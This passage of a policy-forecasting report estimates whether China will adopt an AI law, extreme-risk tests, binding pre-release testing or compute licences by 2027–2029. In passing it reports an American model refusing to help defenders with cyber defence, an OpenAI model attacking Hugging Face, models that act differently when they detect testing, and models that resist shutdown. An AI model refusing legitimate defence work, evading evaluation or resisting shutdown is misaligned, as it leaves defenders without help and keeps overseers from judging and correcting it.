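The rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and chatbots all grew out of the CAC's main job, controlling online content. The CAC knew what it wanted there and had older rules to copy. It has no earlier rule on biological weapons or on models that resist being shut down, which makes a binding rule less likely and its wording harder to predict from the CAC's earlier texts. But officials would need more technical help than they did with news feeds, so published work on testing methods may be a better guide to the details.

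Frontier AI policy also depends on national security and competition with the United States. Security officials have good reason to find out what a model can do to a power grid, which makes tests of cyber abilities more likely. But competition makes leaders reluctant to slow Chinese companies down, so rules that delay releases are less likely, and a licence requirement for training models, or a halt to training, is very unlikely.

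More of the advice on frontier AI is secret. Asia Society describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models. China could do the same. A secret Chinese test would not count as a yes to any of the four questions, so secrecy lowers the estimates for a published standard and a published rule even if officials are testing. It also makes a lack of expert writing less informative. When few law professors write about a subject, officials may not be interested, or the people working on it may be unable to publish.

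### The dialogue with the United States

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, presented this as a chance to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. The previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, had achieved little. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a collection of short commentaries, points out that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side in Geneva.

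This time China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, according to a July Reuters report summarised by Quartz (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that there was no formal AI agreement.

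On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

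Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, but he mentioned no result on testing models in his remarks as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

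The talks could still affect Chinese policy by creating a need for someone to represent China on testing. In 2024 the prospect of an invitation from abroad led the government to set up CnAISDA. Regular talks about test methods might give officials a reason to publish a Chinese method, which raises the estimate for a TC260 standard by a few points but barely changes the estimate for a binding rule. Sheehan expects the most important steps to be domestic and doubts that either country will act because of the other's promises. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, so American negotiators are unlikely to press China for rules.

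The talks could also stop. The trade truce that accompanies them lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new restrictions threaten the improvement in relations.

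### Mythos and the open AI strategy

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Chinese officials tried to get access and failed, according to a contributor to ChinaFile. Beijing's official reaction was muted, but Chinese security companies admitted they had no comparable tool. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued that whoever took the lead in AI agents and computing power would win.

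Mythos showed Chinese officials why a government might want to test a model before anyone else can use it, which makes cyber tests more likely. It also gave them a reason to want a Chinese equivalent quickly, and a ministry that wants one is unlikely to obstruct the companies that might build it. Strict consequences for failing the tests are therefore less likely.

An incident that summer may have strengthened the second reaction. When an OpenAI model attacked the website Hugging Face, the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because an American model had refused to help with cyber defence. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, describes this in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. Chinese developers can now argue that tests that reward refusals would make their models less useful to defenders.

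Loke also analyses Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference, in which Xi put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy. Loke expects officials to forbid clear misuse while they explore risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and sees little reason for them to ban open models altogether. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities were considering limits on exports of the most capable models. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin suggests that officials may not yet have told the laboratories about the limits, may have disagreed among themselves, or may have planned something narrower than a general move away from openness.

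A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the open strategy makes testing before release more useful. But a strict test would sometimes block the kind of release that Xi has praised. The strategy therefore probably has little net effect on the likelihood of tests, while making licences and halts less likely.

### A comprehensive law by the end of 2027

A law counts only if it is about AI in general and the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes it. A short framework law or a "promotion" law would qualify, but an AI chapter in a law on another subject would not.

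Besides the drafts from CASS and Zhejiang University, experts at Nanjing University have written a "Basic AI Law", which divides liability for harm among developers, providers, deployers and users according to their fault, control and share in causing it. Other scholars want officials to wait. The government promises faster work, but the legislature's plan for 2026 gives no date.

The CASS expert draft of China's privacy law dates from 2005, 16 years before the law passed. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led another expert draft in 2019, then took part in the whole legislative process for the 2021 law, which resembles that draft in some respects. A complete expert draft therefore did not mean that a law was close. Forecasters would probably have learned more from how far official drafting had got.

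A bill normally takes six to fourteen months from first reading to passage, so for an AI law to pass by the end of 2027, a bill would have to reach the Standing Committee by about the end of June that year. The chance of that is perhaps 10–20%, since no official draft is public and no ministry has publicly taken charge of one. A bill that arrived by then would have about a 50% chance of passing by December, because six months is the fast end of the normal range. The overall chance of passage by the end of 2027 is therefore 5–10%. The chance of passage by the end of 2029 is much higher, perhaps 30–50%.

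### A TC260 test for extreme risks by the end of 2027

The question resolves yes only if TC260 issues a final technical document or national standard that sets out how companies should test a model for at least one extreme risk. The risks that count are help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. A general test for forbidden content would not be enough.

Several institutions are already working on such methods. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has built ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance is developing evaluation standards and a scale for grading how well organisations manage safety. At the July conference, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety and behaviour as an agent.

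TC260's latest safety framework lists all three extreme risks, and its working group WG9 is already considering AI standards. Proposals for tests have also been more successful than most expert proposals, as with the chatbot tests of 2023.

The chance that WG9 or another part of TC260 publishes a suitable draft by the end of September 2027 is about 60–75%. If one does, the chance of a final text by December is about 60%. The chatbot tests went from draft to technical document in under five months, but tests for extreme risks are harder to agree on. The overall chance of a final text by December is therefore 36–45%. The chance of a national standard being in force by then is below 10%, because the chatbot standard took two years.

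Chinese frontier AI policy is most likely to address weapons and cyberattacks. TC260 already measures how often a chatbot refuses to answer, and could add questions about pathogens without much new work. Graylin expects little from proposals on loss of control but thinks those on cyber, biological and chemical misuse have better prospects. Loss of control is also difficult to test because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

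### A binding test before release by the end of 2028

This question resolves yes only if a ministry rule, State Council regulation or law requires developers to test for an extreme risk before they release a model. The deadline is a year later because the rule would probably start from a draft that has not been written yet.

The 2024 scholars' proposal and Li Yangchun's scheme of self-assessment and spot checks both point toward tests for extreme risks, but no binding text requires them.

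The new mechanisms in the CASS draft have a poor record, which is evidence against China adopting a duty to test models before release. But such testing is closer to current practice than a new agency or huge fines would be, because the CAC already makes companies test their chatbots before it approves them.

The chance that ministries publish a draft rule on powerful models or AI agents by February 2028 is about 50–60%. Agents are the more likely subject. They were the main addition to TC260's framework in 2026, and legal scholars are already doing preparatory work on them. According to ChinaFile, the China University of Political Science and Law put the limits and authorisation of agents first on its March 2026 list of research topics. If a draft is published, the chance that it requires tests for an extreme risk, most naturally cyberattacks, is perhaps 40–50%. That requirement would then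 have a 75–80% chance of surviving into a final rule by the end of 2028, because ministries usually finish their drafts and keep the main tools, though they do relax duties that nobody knows how to carry out. Multiplying these estimates gives a 15–24% chance of a final rule that requires such tests by the end of 2028.

The CAC made filing a condition for launching chatbots without writing that into a rule, and it could add cyber or weapons tests to the filing process in the same way. Counting such a change would raise the estimate to perhaps 30–45%, though outsiders might not hear of it for some time unless companies or their lawyers described it.

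### Licences by computing power, or a halt, by the end of 2028

The answer to this question is yes only if the government requires permits for AI development above some amount of computing power, or orders all developers to stop training more capable models. An order to withdraw one product would not count.

The closest expert proposals do not go this far. The CASS draft based its permits on a list that officials would draw up. The 2024 scholars proposed a computing-power threshold that would trigger registration and risk assessments, not permits. The safety advocates' "red lines" would bind China only if other countries accepted them too. TC260's framework, an official document, puts innovation first.

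Computing power would also be an awkward basis for a licence. According to Graylin and colleagues, the most advanced Chinese models still rely largely on foreign chips in data centres outside China, so a Chinese regulator would have to count computing done abroad. American restrictions already limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. A computing threshold might still be useful for deciding which companies must run tests, which is a more likely use.

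The chance that China requires permits to develop powerful models by the end of 2028 is about 5–10%. If it does, the chance that computing power is one of the criteria is around 40%, so the overall chance of a permit requirement based at least partly on computing power is 2–4%. A halt to development has less than a 1% chance, since leaders would be giving up a technology they treat as central to growth and to competition with the United States. An export permit for the strongest models, like the one reported in July, is much more likely than a development permit or a halt, but it would control who outside China can use a model rather than how companies develop it.

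### Writing for foreign readers

Some analysts would distrust these forecasts because much of the expert writing that reaches foreigners was written for them. Chinese scientists who attend international dialogues discuss extinction and loss of control in English, but Chinese regulators mean something narrower by safety, as Graylin heard in Shanghai. Sheehan notes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power in the Chinese system. One ChinaFile contributor reports that critics of the talks expect Beijing to use them as cover for complaints about export controls. On this view, someone who reads only English-language statements will expect rules on extreme risks far too soon.

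The warning is fair for some of the writing. In an English-language commentary in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, which doesn't help forecast what a Chinese company will have to do. Several people at the July conference spontaneously supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They may have been sincere, but none of them could commit a ministry to supporting it.

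The same concerns also appear in Chinese texts that officials use at home, above all TC260's frameworks. Experts also write for Chinese readers. The legal scholars who put agents at the top of their research list wrote in Chinese, six months before TC260 made agents the main subject of its new framework.

Readers can guard against the problem by comparing Chinese and English texts. CnAISDA's launch document went further in English than in Chinese, and the Chinese version was the better guide to what followed. The estimates above give almost no weight to proposals that appear only in English or only in joint statements with foreigners. This is one reason the estimate for a halt is so low, even though some of China's most respected scientists have warned of extinction. This weight could be too low if advocates of these proposals are also making their case in internal reports, and outsiders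 cannot check whether they are.

### Signals that should change the estimates

Each row gives a revised estimate if that signal appears and nothing else changes.

| Signal | Estimate it changes | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Standing Committee gives an AI bill its first reading by June 2027 | Law | About 50% |
| The State Council's 2027 plan names an AI bill to submit and a ministry in charge | Law | 15–20% |
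| No first reading by the end of June 2027 | Law | 1–2% |
| WG9 publishes a draft test for an extreme risk by September 2027 | TC260 test | About 60% |
| | Binding rule | 20–30% |
| No such draft by the end of September 2027 | TC260 test | Below 5% |
| The CAC publishes a draft rule that requires tests for an extreme risk | Binding rule | 75–80% |
| A Chinese testing institute gains the power to demand models before release | Binding rule | 30–40% |
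| A serious incident in China, such as a major cyberattack by an AI agent | Binding rule | 30–45% |
| | Licence or halt | 5–10% |
| An official text sets a threshold of computing power for any duty | Licence or halt | About 10% |

Forecasters should give an incident inside China far more weight than one abroad. The outcry over the Zao app soon led to a binding rule, while the attack on Hugging Face seems only to have changed the wording of a voluntary framework. A second foreign incident of that kind would justify raising the estimated probability of a TC260 test by a few percentage points and that of a binding rule hardly at all.

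Some signals are too gradual to list in the table. If the new American chip controls leave Chinese companies further behind, the control-and-growth cycle suggests that leaders will ease the pressure on them, and the estimate for a binding rule should fall by several points. A Chinese model with abilities like those of Mythos would raise that estimate, because officials would have to decide whether to let its developer publish it. A breakdown of the talks with Washington should lower the estimate for a TC260 test only slightly, because the committee was working on AI standards before the talks began and would probably continue.

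New expert drafts of an AI law should not change any of the estimates, since earlier drafts had no visible effect on the legislature's timetable. News that one of the experts who wrote them had joined an official drafting group, as Zhang Xinbao did for the privacy law, would be more useful for forecasting than another complete draft.
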